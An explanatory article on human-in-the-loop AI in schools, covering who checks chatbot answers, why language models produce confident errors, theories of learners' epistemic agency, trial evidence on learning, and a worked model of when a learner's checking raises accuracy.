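# Learners as judges of AI answers: human-in-the-loop AI in education

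## Who checks the answer when a classroom uses AI

Human-in-the-loop AI in education is the use of AI in teaching where a person, who may be a teacher, a tutor or the student, must review or decide before the system's output takes effect. Suppose a pupil asks a chatbot to solve 3(x − 2) = 12. The chatbot multiplies the x by 3 but not the 2, and writes 3x − 2 = 12. It then correctly gets 3x = 14 and x = 14/3 from that equation. The right expansion is 3x − 6 = 12, which gives x = 6. Someone now has to take the judging role, which means deciding whether 14/3 is correct and whether to accept, investigate, change or reject it.

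In a learner-in-the-loop arrangement, the school leaves the pupil to judge the AI's answer. The answer goes straight to the pupil's screen, and the pupil either copies it down or questions it, perhaps because substituting 14/3 into the equation gives 8 instead of 12. This takes no staff time, but the pupil making the decision is someone who needed help with the topic, in this case brackets.

In a teacher-in-the-loop arrangement, a tutor reviews the chatbot's draft before the pupil sees it. The tutor spots the bad expansion and either sends the correct answer, x = 6, or discards the draft and asks the pupil what the 3 in front of the bracket does. The term also covers a teacher who reads the exchange afterwards and addresses the mistake in the next lesson, though by then the pupil may have done a page of homework the wrong way.

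Sometimes nobody checks the answer, as when a pupil asks a chatbot at home, copies the answer and moves on. On screen this looks the same as the learner-in-the-loop arrangement, because in both cases an unreviewed answer reaches the pupil. A school that tells pupils to check chatbot answers has given them the job of judging, but they may not do it. Many schools have not assigned that job at all. Menard's opinion piece *Schools Should Judge AI by What Students Can Explain Without It* (December 2026) cites an NPR/Ipsos poll from June of that year. Of the 545 US schoolteachers in the poll, 78 percent agreed that schools should teach responsible use of AI, but only a third said their own school had a formal policy on how students use it.

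### Why a wrong answer can read like a right one

A chatbot of this kind runs on a large language model, a program that writes a reply piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text, so that it learns the patterns of the language. They then adjust it further in post-training, often to reduce false statements.

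In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) showed mathematically that errors arise in pretraining, the first stage of training, even if every sentence in the training text is true. Models rarely make spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the text. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, and a model that has not learned it can still produce a date. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model can be expected to give false answers for at least a fifth of birthdays. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

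Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against teaching a model to admit doubt during post-training. Most award a point for a correct answer and nothing for a blank or an "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that abstains when unsure. Students have the same reason to bluff on exams marked this way.

Unlike a birthday, the answer to an algebra problem follows from rules, but models can also fit a rule badly. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The strongest models of late 2026 seldom get an equation as simple as the pupil's wrong. Their mistakes appear in harder material, where they are also harder to see. The simple equation still shows well what such a mistake looks like. The incorrect line 3x − 2 = 12 has the same layout and confident tone as the correct line, 3x − 6 = 12. Every step after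 it is valid, so a pupil who follows the working from the second line down will find nothing wrong.

### Where "human in the loop" came from

The "loop" was originally a control circuit in a machine. A sensor measures what the machine is doing, and a controller compares this with what it should be doing and sends back a correction. *The Human Operator in Control Systems* (Bekey, 1969), a NASA-sponsored tutorial, treated the person as one component of such a circuit. A driver or pilot watches the gap between the desired course and the actual one, and moves a wheel or stick to close it. Such research began with tank turrets and anti-aircraft guns in the Second World War. Later the computer took over the moment-to-moment steering and the person supervised it. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) quotes the engineer Thomas Sheridan's definition of this arrangement, supervisory control, in which the computer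 closes the loop by itself while human operators reprogram it from time to time and keep receiving information from it.

In machine learning, the human's role changed to supplying corrections that train the program. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003), by Fails and Olsen, proposed a cycle in which a user trains a program, views its output and corrects it. Their demonstration, Crayons, let people with no background in the field teach a computer to pick out an object in a picture. The user brushed a few strokes over the foreground and background, the program divided up the whole image, and the user added strokes wherever the division was wrong. *Human-in-the-loop machine learning* (2023), by Mosqueira-Rey, Hernández-Pereira and colleagues, sorts the many later variants by who controls the learning, from systems that choose which questions to ask the human to systems in which a human expert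 directs the teaching.

The phrase therefore already had two meanings when it reached schools: a person who can stop or steer a system, and a person whose feedback improves it. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to conflating the two. They point out that nobody designed learning loops to provide oversight, and that a system that simply issues a decision has no return path, so it has no loop. They worry that the phrase implies safety that nobody has measured. They cite Vaccaro and colleagues' review of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. They advise asking, wherever the phrase appears, what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it.

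In education, "human in the loop" has mostly meant oversight of AI, usually by teachers. In 2023, the U.S. Department of Education's *AI and the Future of Teaching and Learning* made "Emphasize Humans-in-the-Loop" its first recommendation, explaining that it rejected the idea of AI replacing teachers. The Department compared the future it wanted to riding an electric bicycle, where the rider keeps full control but works less hard. The recommendation mentions "other people" besides teachers, but doesn't say whether they include students who use chatbots.

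The term's use has changed little since. In *From Content Generation to Content Validation*, an essay of April 2026, Lo Duca argues that AI has made teaching material so easy to produce that the scarce skill is now telling what "sounds right" from what "is right", and assigns that task to educators. On December 2, 2026, EdSurge's *Why a Teacher in the Loop Isn’t Optional in the Classroom* described "teacher in the loop" as the classroom version of the older phrase. The article discussed a study led by Candace Walkington of Southern Methodist University, in which seven middle-school mathematics teachers used ChatGPT to rewrite word problems around their students' interests and repeatedly had to fix the results. Walkington said that adapting the output took no less effort than it had three years earlier, even with training. The teachers knew both the mathematics and their students, so their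 corrections offer some evidence about teachers as reviewers but don't show whether a student would have noticed the same faults.

Students appear in the loop much less often. Tarun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems for Adaptive Learning Using Generative AI*, note that most such systems in education centre on educators or designers. They built one for students, a chatbot for a programming topic with five buttons under each reply, from "Excellent" to "Terrible", and it used these ratings to adjust later replies. Over about 200 turns, the students pressed a button 19 times. The version with buttons scored 8.65 out of 10 for correctness, against 9.81 for an otherwise similar version without them. Another language model gave those scores, and they cover only eight sessions, so the gap deserves little weight. The 19 presses are more informative, because they suggest that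 giving students a way to judge answers does not by itself get them to do it. A press of "Terrible" could mean that the reply was incorrect, irrelevant or just unhelpful, so the record would not show whether a student had caught an error.

### Catching errors and producing learning

Checking an AI answer can stop a wrong answer from doing harm, and it can teach the person who checks it. In a hospital or a bank, preventing harm is usually the whole point. In a school, the learning matters more, because a pupil's understanding of brackets stays useful for years after the answer to one algebra problem has stopped mattering.

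Checking a chatbot's answer can serve either error control or learning without serving the other. Suppose the tutor corrects the chatbot's draft and the pupil receives a clean x = 6. The error is caught, but the pupil has learned no more than a correct chatbot would have taught, and only the tutor, who already knew how, practised expanding a bracket. Now suppose a teacher puts the faulty solution on the board and asks the class to find the mistake, and half the class misses it. The class is a poor filter for errors, but after twenty minutes of arguing about where the 6 went, the pupils may have learned what the lesson was meant to teach.

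Some older evidence suggests that correcting a machine can teach the person correcting it. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes students who used Wekinator, a program that learns to turn gestures into sounds from examples the user supplies. While training their instruments, the students learned to recognise noise in their own examples and to give clearer ones. A professional cellist who tried to train the program to recognise bowing gestures discovered that their own bowing was less precise than they had believed. These are observations of a few people, with no comparison group. The users could also hear at once when the result was wrong, whereas a pupil looking at an answer like x = 14/3 gets no such signal.

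Error control and learning need different measurements. For error control, researchers record the detection rate, which is the share of wrong AI answers that a person rejects, and the false-rejection rate, which is the share of correct answers that the person rejects. They need both because a pupil who rejects every answer would have a perfect detection rate but get no benefit from the chatbot. To measure learning, researchers need to use a test.

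### How to read the experiments

The most trustworthy evidence about learning comes from randomised trials. Researchers randomly assign pupils, or whole classes, to work with the AI tool or to a control group that works without it. Pupils who choose to use a chatbot may differ from other pupils in keenness or in how far behind they are, and without random assignment the effects of those differences would look like effects of the chatbot. If the control group has a human tutor or a sheet of written hints, the trial compares AI with that help, and little difference between the groups could mean that both worked.

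Researchers usually express the result in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average:

effect = (average score of the AI group − average score of the control group) ÷ standard deviation

If scores on an algebra test have a standard deviation of 10 points and the AI group averages 2 points more than the control group, the effect is 0.2 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile. A trial should also report a confidence interval, the range of effects that fit its data reasonably well. In a small trial, this range is often wide enough to include both a useful gain and a loss.

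Under the psychologist Jacob Cohen's old rule of thumb, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. But effects that are small on that scale are large compared with those of most education programmes tested in the field, according to Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*. The Center for Global Development, a research institute, reports that Kraft found a median effect of 0.10 in randomised trials of education programmes in high-income countries, and proposed calling effects under 0.05 small and those over 0.20 large. Kraft set these thresholds for studies that use standardised achievement tests. An effect of 0.3 on a quiz that researchers wrote themselves and gave ten minutes after the lesson is a weaker result than the same effect on a state examination.

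The most important distinction is between performance, which is what a student does during a task with whatever help is available, and learning, which is what the student retains afterward and can be measured by a test taken without AI. A pupil with a good chatbot can hand in twenty solved equations and still be unable to start on 4(x − 3) = 20 alone. Studies often fail to separate the two. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) discusses a meta-analysis, which pooled results from 69 studies and reported a large effect of ChatGPT and similar tools on "student learning". According to the paper, this effect probably reflects immediate success at the task.

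*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a survey of trials from 2023 to 2026, uses stricter criteria. It includes only randomised studies of at least 50 students, with a control group that had no AI and an outcome measured on an unassisted test. In one of these trials, some students used ChatGPT and others used an AI tool named Iris, and both groups scored higher than the control group on the exercise. On the supervised test afterwards, neither group outscored the control group, with differences of −0.01 standard deviations for ChatGPT and −0.07 for Iris.

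The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes the same pattern in several studies of general-purpose chatbots, where students with access produce better work than their peers but lose that advantage, or sometimes do worse than their peers, in exams without AI. It also reports that students tend to make lasting gains with tools designed or used with a deliberate teaching purpose.

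## What it means for a learner to be an epistemic agent

Philosophers and education researchers call someone an epistemic agent ("epistemic" means to do with knowledge) if they form, test and revise beliefs for reasons and can answer for those beliefs when asked. An unassisted test can show that a pupil can solve 3(x − 2) = 12 alone, but it reveals less about why the pupil believes that x = 6. They may have worked it out, or they may be repeating a routine that a teacher or a chatbot supplied.

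Researchers still disagree about the details of the definition. *Defining Epistemic Agency*, a 2026 University of Oklahoma thesis, asked focus groups of educational psychologists and epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, how to define the term. It calls for a definition that covers both how people handle knowledge and how they ought to. Philosophical accounts tend to start from what makes a belief responsible, and educational accounts from who makes the decisions in a classroom.

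### Knowing that an answer is right and understanding why

Suppose a reliable tutor tells the pupil that x = 6, and the pupil believes it. Most philosophers would say the pupil now knows that x = 6. They call this knowledge by testimony, or knowing something on another's word. People get most of what they know about history and medicine this way, and even their own date of birth. If the pupil cannot check the answer, the pupil is also epistemically dependent on the tutor.

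In *Understanding Why* (2016), the philosopher Alison Hills argues that a person who understands why something is true has a kind of control over the reasons for it. Such a person can follow someone else's explanation and give one in their own words. They can also draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in a similar case that nobody has explained to them. For example, a pupil who understands why 3(x − 2) equals 3x − 6 might say that if three bags are each missing two sweets, six sweets are missing in total. Given 5(x + 1) = 20, the same pupil can write 5x + 5 = 20 and get x = 3.

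On Hills's account, a person can know the reason for something and still not understand it. The tutor might add that the 3 multiplies everything in the bracket, and the pupil might believe this and repeat it correctly. But if the pupil rewrites 5(x + 1) = 20 as 5x + 1 = 20 the next day, they had only taken the tutor's word for it. A chatbot's explanation can leave a pupil in the same position, because the pupil can take that on trust too.

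A pupil can also find an error without understanding it. Substituting 14/3 back into the equation proves the chatbot's answer wrong, but the pupil may still not know that the error came from the bracket.

Relying on expert testimony is often sensible, and a pupil who refused to take anyone's word would learn very little. But a lesson on brackets usually aims at understanding, which testimony alone doesn't provide.

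### Answering for a belief

Catherine Elgin, a philosopher of education at Harvard, ties agency to responsibility. Her essay *Epistemic Agency* (2013) draws on Immanuel Kant, who held that moral people act only on rules they could lay down as members of a community of equals, where everyone both makes the rules and is bound by them. Elgin extends this idea to thinking. Epistemic agents help to make the standards and methods that bind them, and they offer reasons that their peers can respect. Students must therefore learn the rules of a subject and also learn to see themselves as sharing responsibility for them.

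A more modest reading of epistemic agency works better for schools, because a 12-year-old doesn't get to decide how brackets expand. On this reading, pupils are epistemic agents when they accept the rule because they can see why it holds, perhaps by thinking of the bags of sweets, and can defend it to a classmate who objects. A pupil who multiplies both terms only because the chatbot did so has the correct rule but couldn't justify it.

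Elgin's later book, *Epistemic Ecology* (2025), describes agents who learn to rely on shared resources, such as a community's standards for correcting mistakes, and who also add to those resources. In New Books Network's summary, Elgin argues that autonomy and interdependence reinforce each other. According to Harvard's page for the book, Elgin also values responsible disagreement because it can expose faults in what people currently accept. A student who consults a textbook, a teacher or a chatbot can therefore still be an epistemic agent, depending on what they do with the information.

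Some philosophers doubt that belief involves agency at all. Nobody can decide to believe that 3 × 2 = 7, so believing doesn't look much like an action. A chapter about the epistemologist Ernest Sosa, also titled *Epistemic Agency*, argues that his theory could drop the notion of agency without loss because it has other ways of explaining why we evaluate beliefs as good or bad. This matters less for schools than for epistemology, because teachers can teach and assess actions that pupils can choose, such as substituting an answer back into the equation, asking for a reason, or leaving an unchecked line out of their homework.

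### Who decides in mathematics and science lessons

Educators were debating who should decide whether an answer is right long before chatbots. In 1991, *Professional Standards for Teaching Mathematics*, published by the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics (NCTM), a North American teachers' association, called for five changes in classrooms. One was a shift toward verifying answers with logic and mathematical evidence, and away from relying on the teacher as the sole authority. A pupil who substitutes 14/3 into the equation and finds that it doesn't work is doing what the NCTM asked for. Asking the teacher "Is this right?" doesn't meet that standard, and neither does asking a second chatbot, unless it gives a reason that the pupil can follow and test.

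School algebra suits this standard unusually well because pupils can check many answers on paper. In history or biology, the evidence may be in an archive or laboratory that they will never visit.

Marlene Scardamalia and Carl Bereiter wanted students to do more than verify answers. In *Higher Levels of Agency for Children in Knowledge Building* (1991), they argued that teachers usually keep the most demanding thinking for themselves, such as deciding what is worth asking or noticing what the class has not yet understood. Their software, CSILE (later Knowledge Forum), gave a class a shared database where students posted theories and questions and built on each other's notes. Scardamalia (2002) called the aim collective cognitive responsibility, meaning that every student, as well as the teacher, is responsible for whether the class's knowledge advances. By that standard, a student who correctly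 marks chatbot answers but never raises a question has taken on only a small part of the work.

Much of the present use of the term "epistemic agent" comes from science education. In *Examining Classroom Science Practice Communities*, Stroupe (2014) defined epistemic agents as people who take, or are given, responsibility for shaping a community's knowledge and practice. The study followed five first-year science teachers in the Pacific Northwest of the United States who had all taken the same training course from Stroupe. Stroupe observed each teacher in October, throughout one unit between January and April, and again near the end of the school year.

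Three of the teachers treated students' ideas as material for the class to work on. In Maria's class, a student named Fernando proposed that the Earth is closer to the sun in summer than in winter. This is a common mistake (the Earth is closest in early January, during the northern winter). Maria didn't correct it. The class wrote the hypothesis on a poster and returned to it after each activity to review it against their evidence, until Fernando acknowledged that the data did not support it. One of Maria's students remarked that in other science classes "we just have to be right".

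The other two teachers mostly sorted ideas into right and wrong. When a student asked Lucy why an atom's outer shell could hold three electrons but not four, Lucy said that it was complicated and that the class should stay on task. At the end of the lesson, each student had to state one correct fact about valence electrons on the way out. Stroupe calls this teaching "breadcrumb epistemology", because the teacher lays a trail of questions to an answer she has already chosen.

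In the first three classrooms, students began asking each other for evidence and proposing their own tests. Stroupe saw none of this in the other two. This is decent evidence that students act as agents when a teacher gives them the chance, although the sample is tiny and Stroupe picked the teachers partly for the habits they had shown in training. Stroupe, a self-described advocate of the first style, also analysed all the data alone. The study compared how students took part, so it does not show whether the students in Maria's class learned more science than those in Lucy's.

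Students who do experiments and argue about them may still be following a plan that others set. Miller, Manz and colleagues (2018), in *Addressing the Epistemic Elephant in the Room*, found a contradiction in the Next Generation Science Standards, which were published in 2013 to reform American science teaching. Students are expected to do science, but other people have already selected the practices they should imitate and the content they should arrive at. Miller and colleagues therefore describe epistemic agency as the power to shape how a community produces knowledge, which a student can lack even while reasoning very well.

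Handing over this power takes effort. *Fostering students' epistemic agency through the co-configuration of moth research* (Stroupe, Caballero and White, 2018) describes a 22-day unit in which a science educator and two scientists joined a sixth-grade teacher to give 90 students a real part in studying moths. In *Tensions in Fostering Student Epistemic Agency Through Sensemaking in Elementary Science*, Bae, Hogan and Hayes studied five elementary teachers whom a training project had identified as innovators and found persistent tensions even in their classrooms.

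### Four parts of agency

These traditions emphasise different responsibilities. Scardamalia and Bereiter wanted students to set the question. Miller and colleagues ask who chooses the standards for good evidence and proper method. The NCTM was concerned with judging the claim, and Elgin with answering for the result. A student can keep some of these responsibilities and lose others.

Miller and colleagues discuss a seventh-grade class that investigates which of two lakes is more at risk of invasion by the spiny water flea, a tiny crustacean. Suppose a pupil in a class like this uses a chatbot to complete a worksheet that lists water temperature and boat traffic as the factors to compare. The chatbot names the northern lake because more boats visit it. The pupil looks up the boat counts, finds that the chatbot has swapped the two lakes, and rejects the answer. The pupil has judged the claim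 well, but the question came from the curriculum and the standards came from the worksheet. The pupil is accountable for the result only if they have to give reasons for it, for example by defending their choice in front of the class rather than just giving the teacher the name of a lake.

How much the pupil decides can change during the lesson. The pupil might point out that water fleas also travel on fishing gear, so boat counts alone will miss some of the risk, and persuade the class to add fishing to the comparison. The pupil would then have helped choose the standards. Or the pupil might pick their own question, about a pond near home, then let the chatbot decide which evidence matters and hand in its conclusion unread. That pupil has set the question but left the standards and the judging to the chatbot. If the teacher asks about the result, the pupil will still have to answer for it,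 and will probably do so badly.

Stroupe argues that judging correctness is not enough to make someone an epistemic agent, and contrasts working on ideas as an agent with merely judging them "right" or "wrong". The worst lessons in the study were full of right-or-wrong verdicts. But those verdicts came mainly from the teacher, and the students had little chance to test them, unlike a pupil who tests a chatbot's answer.

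How the pupil reaches the verdict matters more. Suppose two pupils both reject a chatbot's answer, x = 14/3, one after looking it up in the answer key and the other after substituting it into the equation. An experiment that counts rejected errors would record the same detection rate for both, but only the second pupil could explain the verdict to someone who had no answer key. A pupil who judges with reasons they can defend meets the basic definition of an epistemic agent, even when someone else set the problem, but a pupil who only matches answers against a key does not. Neither pupil has the power that Miller and colleagues have in mind, because neither influences what the class investigates or how.

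### Whether a learner can share agency with a machine

When a chatbot drafts an explanation and proposes the next step, it does work that students or teachers used to do. Education theorists disagree about how to describe this. Some say that the student and the machine share epistemic agency, while others insist that a human must remain accountable for every claim. Both sides offer definitions and frameworks, sometimes illustrated with cases, but none of these proposals has itself been tested yet.

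In *Strengthening Human Epistemic Agency in the Symbiotic Learning Partnership*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue for shared epistemic agency between people and generative AI. In their framework, what a student gains from AI depends on the student's epistemic stance, or general attitude to knowledge. An absolutist expects one right answer from an authority, and is likely to treat the chatbot as that authority. A multiplist regards most answers as matters of opinion, and so has little reason to check any of them. An evaluativist weighs answers by the evidence for them. Wu and colleagues expect students with adaptive stances to benefit more from AI, and expect repeated use to change students' stances.

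*Learning with machines* (2026) defines epistemic co-agency as a stance that the learner takes, although the term suggests two equal parties. While reasoning with an AI, the learner challenges the assumptions in its output, exposes its contradictions and asserts "epistemic sovereignty" over the result.

*Generative AI User Experience* (Zhai, 2026) gives a fuller account of how the work is divided, called the Human-AI Epistemic Partnership Theory. It describes three unwritten "contracts" between a user and an AI system. The epistemic contract covers what to trust and what counts as knowledge, the agency contract covers who does the thinking, and the accountability contract covers whose work it is and who is responsible if it is wrong. Users seldom notice these expectations until something goes wrong or a teacher has to grade the work. They also revise them with experience, so a student who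 catches a chatbot in a mistake may trust it less on the next problem.

Zhai applies the theory to two existing systems. In CLAIS, an AI speaker joins a group of three or four trainee teachers and takes turns with them in explaining material. The trainees rated its explanations as accurate and reliable. Zhai sees a risk in this, because people who find a source dependable may stop questioning it. ArgueAgent pairs students who hold different ideas about a scientific phenomenon and raises counterarguments when their discussion stalls. The students have to defend their claims, but Zhai worries that they may come to depend on the AI to tell them when to doubt. These are Zhai's interpretations, not measured effects. They suggest that an AI can take over the judging either by supplying answers that nobody questions or by doing all of the questioning itself.

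Li and Zheng (2026), in *Generativism*, go furthest in treating the AI as a partner. They define learning as a person and an AI system deliberately building knowledge together through repeated exchanges. Students have usually had to understand something before they could produce a polished version of it, but Li and Zheng observe that with AI, a student can start from a polished answer and learn by questioning it. Their theory has four parts: a partnership in which the learner questions what the AI offers, a deliberate division of the work, the skills to prompt and evaluate the system, and the habit of monitoring one's own understanding. They state that the theory is untested.

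On the other side, Poudyal (2026), in *Reclaiming Epistemic Agency*, makes human accountability a limit on every use of AI in education and sets three conditions. Students and teachers must be able to question and cross-check what the AI produces. Institutions must tell students in plain terms where a tool's training data came from and what biases it may carry. Finally, people must not hand over moral or intellectual responsibility to AI, so a final grade or a disciplinary decision cannot rest on an AI's output alone.

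Poudyal illustrates this with undergraduates who write a literature review with an AI assistant. The assignment states which tasks they may delegate, such as summarising a single source, and which they may not, such as building the argument that connects the sources. Students write a thesis statement and an outline before they open the AI tool. They hand in the finished draft with a short commentary on which of the tool's suggestions they accepted, changed or rejected, and why. The instructor alone decides whether the work is good enough. The student judges each suggestion and answers for each decision, and the instructor can use the commentary to question those decisions. Poudyal acknowledges that there is no empirical evidence yet that the framework improves achievement.

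*Epistemic Agency in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026), from the University of Toronto, draws on two philosophers. Charles Peirce described inquiry as the effort to move from real doubt to settled belief. Wilfrid Sellars held that to credit someone with knowledge is to place them in a "space of reasons", where they can justify what they say. A thermometer may show 20 degrees correctly, but it cannot justify the reading. The paper argues that a language model's outputs likewise fall short of knowledge, because they lack reflective control over the reasoning, resistance to revision, and normative commitment (roughly, being bound by what one has asserted). It concludes that AI should support inquiry as a "Knowledge-Building Partner" that claims no authority of its own.

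This argument concerns whether a chatbot can be said to know its answer. If it replies x = 6, the answer is right either way. The claim about reflective control looks weaker than it once did, since current models routinely check and revise their working before they reply. The point about commitment holds up better, because a pupil who hands in x = 14/3 loses the mark and has to explain the mistake, and a more capable chatbot would not change that.

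The two camps disagree less than their vocabulary suggests. Poudyal also speaks of "co-agency", and the Toronto paper also calls for a "partner". Li and Zheng hold that the learner keeps ultimate responsibility for the accuracy of AI-supported work, and they report that Wu and colleagues agree. Nearly everyone allows the machine to contribute to the first three of the four parts of agency but holds the student responsible for the result.

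The remaining dispute is partly about whether the word "agency" fits a machine's contribution. It also raises the practical question of whether students check an AI's answers less when they regard it as a partner. *Agentivism* (Yan and Gašević, 2026) cites research on AI "teachable agents" in which students who credited the AI with more authority tended to elaborate on the content but show less initiative. This is only a weak reason for caution about the language of partnership, because a student can think of a partner as an equal, or even as someone who often gets things wrong.

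### Checking as part of learning

Yan and Gašević treat checking an AI's work as part of learning, while most advice to students treats it as a precaution to take after the AI has finished. Their theory, Agentivism, starts from the gap between performance and learning. They define learning as lasting growth in what a person can do and describe four processes that produce it when AI is involved.

The student first delegates part of the task to the AI. They can do this and still learn, as long as they still frame the problem, set the criteria and decide what counts as acceptable evidence. They then verify the AI's output by comparing it with evidence, alternatives and the requirements of the task. Next, they rebuild the answer as something they can explain and use, which Yan and Gašević call reconstructive internalization. Finally, they try a similar task with less help, which shows whether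 they have learned.

In the earlier example of the faulty equation, the pupil asks the chatbot for a solution but decides for themselves that a correct value of x must make both sides equal. 14/3 fails that test. The pupil works back through the lines, finds that the 2 in the bracket was never multiplied, and writes out the solution again. A week later, the same pupil solves 6(x − 1) = 18 without help and gets x = 4. Checking the answer made the pupil practise the skill the lesson was teaching. Copying the chatbot's answer would not have given the pupil this practice, even if the answer had been the correct x = 6.

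Yan and Gašević derive six predictions from the theory. One is that tools and tasks that require students to verify an answer, compare it with sources or justify accepting it should improve their later performance on new problems, even if students find them less convenient. Another is that the quality of AI-assisted work should be a poor predictor of later unassisted performance when students have barely checked or reworked the AI's answers. They also expect that students who keep delegating without rebuilding the answers will become worse at judging their own competence.

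Some evidence supports parts of this. Yan and Gašević point to research in which people who had to explain or justify a decision before accepting an AI's advice relied less on the advice when it was wrong. But that is evidence about error control, not learning. Li and Zheng describe a more relevant study of two university classes in English as a foreign language. Students who more often questioned the AI's feedback, or checked it against the marking criteria, revised their writing more deeply and transferred more of what they had learned. But nobody assigned those students to check more, and the ones who did may already have been keener or better at English.

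Agentivism describes learning as growth through delegation, verification and reconstruction. But a pupil might read a correct worked solution from a chatbot, never question it, and then solve the next equation alone. By any ordinary measure that pupil has learned something, and they would pass the theory's own test of performing with less support. It seems safer to treat verification as one possible cause of learning, whose effect researchers can measure, than as part of what learning is.

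A fair trial would randomly assign learners to two groups and give both the same AI answers, some of them wrong. Only one group would have to verify each answer and give a reason. Both groups would need equal time with the material, since extra study time alone could produce a gain. Some weeks later, they would take the same test without AI. If the group that verified answers did no better, that would be evidence against the prediction, even if the group had caught many errors.

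## How a learner checks an AI answer, and when checking improves accuracy

To check an AI answer, a learner has to notice that it needs checking, choose a test, run the test and weigh the result. They need all four steps to decide sensibly whether to accept, investigate, change or reject the answer. A mistake at any step can lead them to accept a wrong answer or reject a right one.

### Checking the algebra

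Suppose the pupil has received x = 14/3 as the solution to 3(x − 2) = 12. The layout gives no sign of the error. The pupil may still check the answer because a fraction seems odd when worksheet answers are usually whole numbers, or out of a habit of checking everything. The habit is safer, since many correct answers are fractions and a wrong answer of x = 5 would not look odd.

The quickest test is substitution. Replacing x with 14/3 makes the bracket 14/3 − 2 = 8/3, and 3 × 8/3 = 8. The result should be 12, so 14/3 is wrong. The pupil must know that a solution makes both sides equal, and must be able to subtract fractions. They don't need to know how to expand a bracket, so the test suits someone still learning that.

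But the check only works if the pupil calculates the bracket first. A pupil who shares the chatbot's misconception might repeat the error in the check, turning 3(14/3 − 2) into 3 × 14/3 − 2 = 14 − 2 = 12, and accept the wrong answer.

Solving the equation again has the same weakness. A pupil who expands correctly gets 3x − 6 = 12 and then x = 6, which exposes the error, but one who expands wrongly gets 14/3 again and takes the agreement as confirmation. Dividing both sides by 3 first gives x − 2 = 4 and then x = 6 without any expansion, so it tests this answer better if the pupil knows this method.

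The pupil can also test a single line of the working. If 3(x − 2) and 3x − 2 were the same expression, they would be equal for every value of x, but at x = 1 the first is −3 and the second is 1. This check takes a little more understanding than substituting the final answer, but it shows where the chatbot went wrong.

If the substitution fails, either the answer is wrong or the pupil has made an arithmetic mistake, so it is worth repeating the calculation. If it works, that is strong evidence that the answer is right, because this equation has only one solution. The evidence would be weaker for x² = 9, where x = 3 works but the answer leaves out x = −3.

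If 14/3 fails the check twice, the pupil should reject it. If they have also found the line with the error, they can correct it and rework the lines after it to get x = 6. A pupil who gets 8 on the first check and 12 on the second doesn't yet know enough to reject or correct the answer, and should investigate by trying another method or asking the teacher.

### Checking history and essays

Suppose a chatbot writes that Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles in 1918. The correct year is 1919, but a pupil cannot work that out by calculation, and one who remembers that the fighting stopped in November 1918 may find the wrong date more believable. To check the date, the pupil has to consult another source, such as a textbook, an encyclopaedia or the treaty itself.

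This test requires more knowledge of sources than of the treaty. The pupil must judge which sources are likely to be right and whether they are independent. Three websites that copied the date from the same place count as one source. The pupil also still depends on other people's knowledge, because they now trust the textbook for the date, though textbooks usually have an editor.

A claim about causes is harder to check than a date. If a chatbot writes that the Treaty of Versailles caused the Second World War, a pupil can check the facts it offers in support and look for other causes that historians propose. The pupil then judges how well the evidence supports the claim, and two careful pupils could disagree.

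There may be no single test for an AI answer about an essay. Suppose a chatbot tells a student that their second paragraph is the weakest because it contains no evidence. The student can reread the paragraph to check for evidence, but whether it is the weakest is a question of quality. The student can compare it with the mark scheme or with essays that teachers have already graded, though good teachers might still disagree. The student needs evaluative judgement, the ability to judge the quality of one's own work and other people's. It develops slowly, and a student who asks a chatbot for feedback on an essay may not have much of it yet.

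### When checking makes answers more accurate

For questions that do have a right answer, a short calculation shows whether a learner's checking improves the final result. It uses four quantities:

- a is the AI's accuracy, the share of its answers that are right.
- d is the learner's detection rate (wrong answers rejected).
- f is the learner's false-rejection rate (right answers rejected).
- q is the chance that the learner's replacement for a rejected answer is right.

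The learner can end up with a right answer in three ways. They can accept a right answer from the AI, reject a right answer but arrive back at it by their own work, or reject a wrong answer and replace it with a right one. Adding these up gives:

final accuracy = a(1 − f) + a·f·q + (1 − a)·d·q

This is higher than the AI's own accuracy, a, only if:

(1 − a)·d·q > a·f·(1 − q)

The left side is the share of answers that the learner corrects, and the right side is the share that the learner changes from correct to incorrect. As the AI improves, the learner has fewer errors to correct and more chances to introduce them.

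Suppose a learner rejects half of a chatbot's wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones, and 60 percent of the learner's replacements are right. If the chatbot gets 70 questions out of 100 right, the learner corrects 9 wrong answers and spoils 2.8 right ones on average, so accuracy rises to 76.2 percent. If the chatbot gets 90 right, the learner corrects 3 and spoils 3.6, and accuracy falls to 89.4 percent. If it gets 99 right, the learner corrects 0.3 and spoils about 4, and accuracy falls to about 95.3 percent. For this learner, checking improves accuracy only when the chatbot is right less than about 88 percent of the time.

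A reliable test makes checking useful at much higher levels of AI accuracy. If substitution lets the same learner reject 95 percent of wrong answers and only 1 percent of right ones, checking helps until the AI's accuracy reaches about 99.3 percent. The learner can also test their own replacement the same way and try again if it fails, which should raise q. If q rises to 0.9, the break-even point moves to about 99.9 percent.

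| AI accuracy | After an ordinary check (d = 0.5, f = 0.1, q = 0.6) | After a reliable test (d = 0.95, f = 0.01, q = 0.6) | After a reliable test, also used on replacements (q = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 76.2% | 86.8% | 95.6% |
| 90% | 89.4% | 95.3% | 98.5% |
| 99% | 95.3% | 99.2% | 99.8% |

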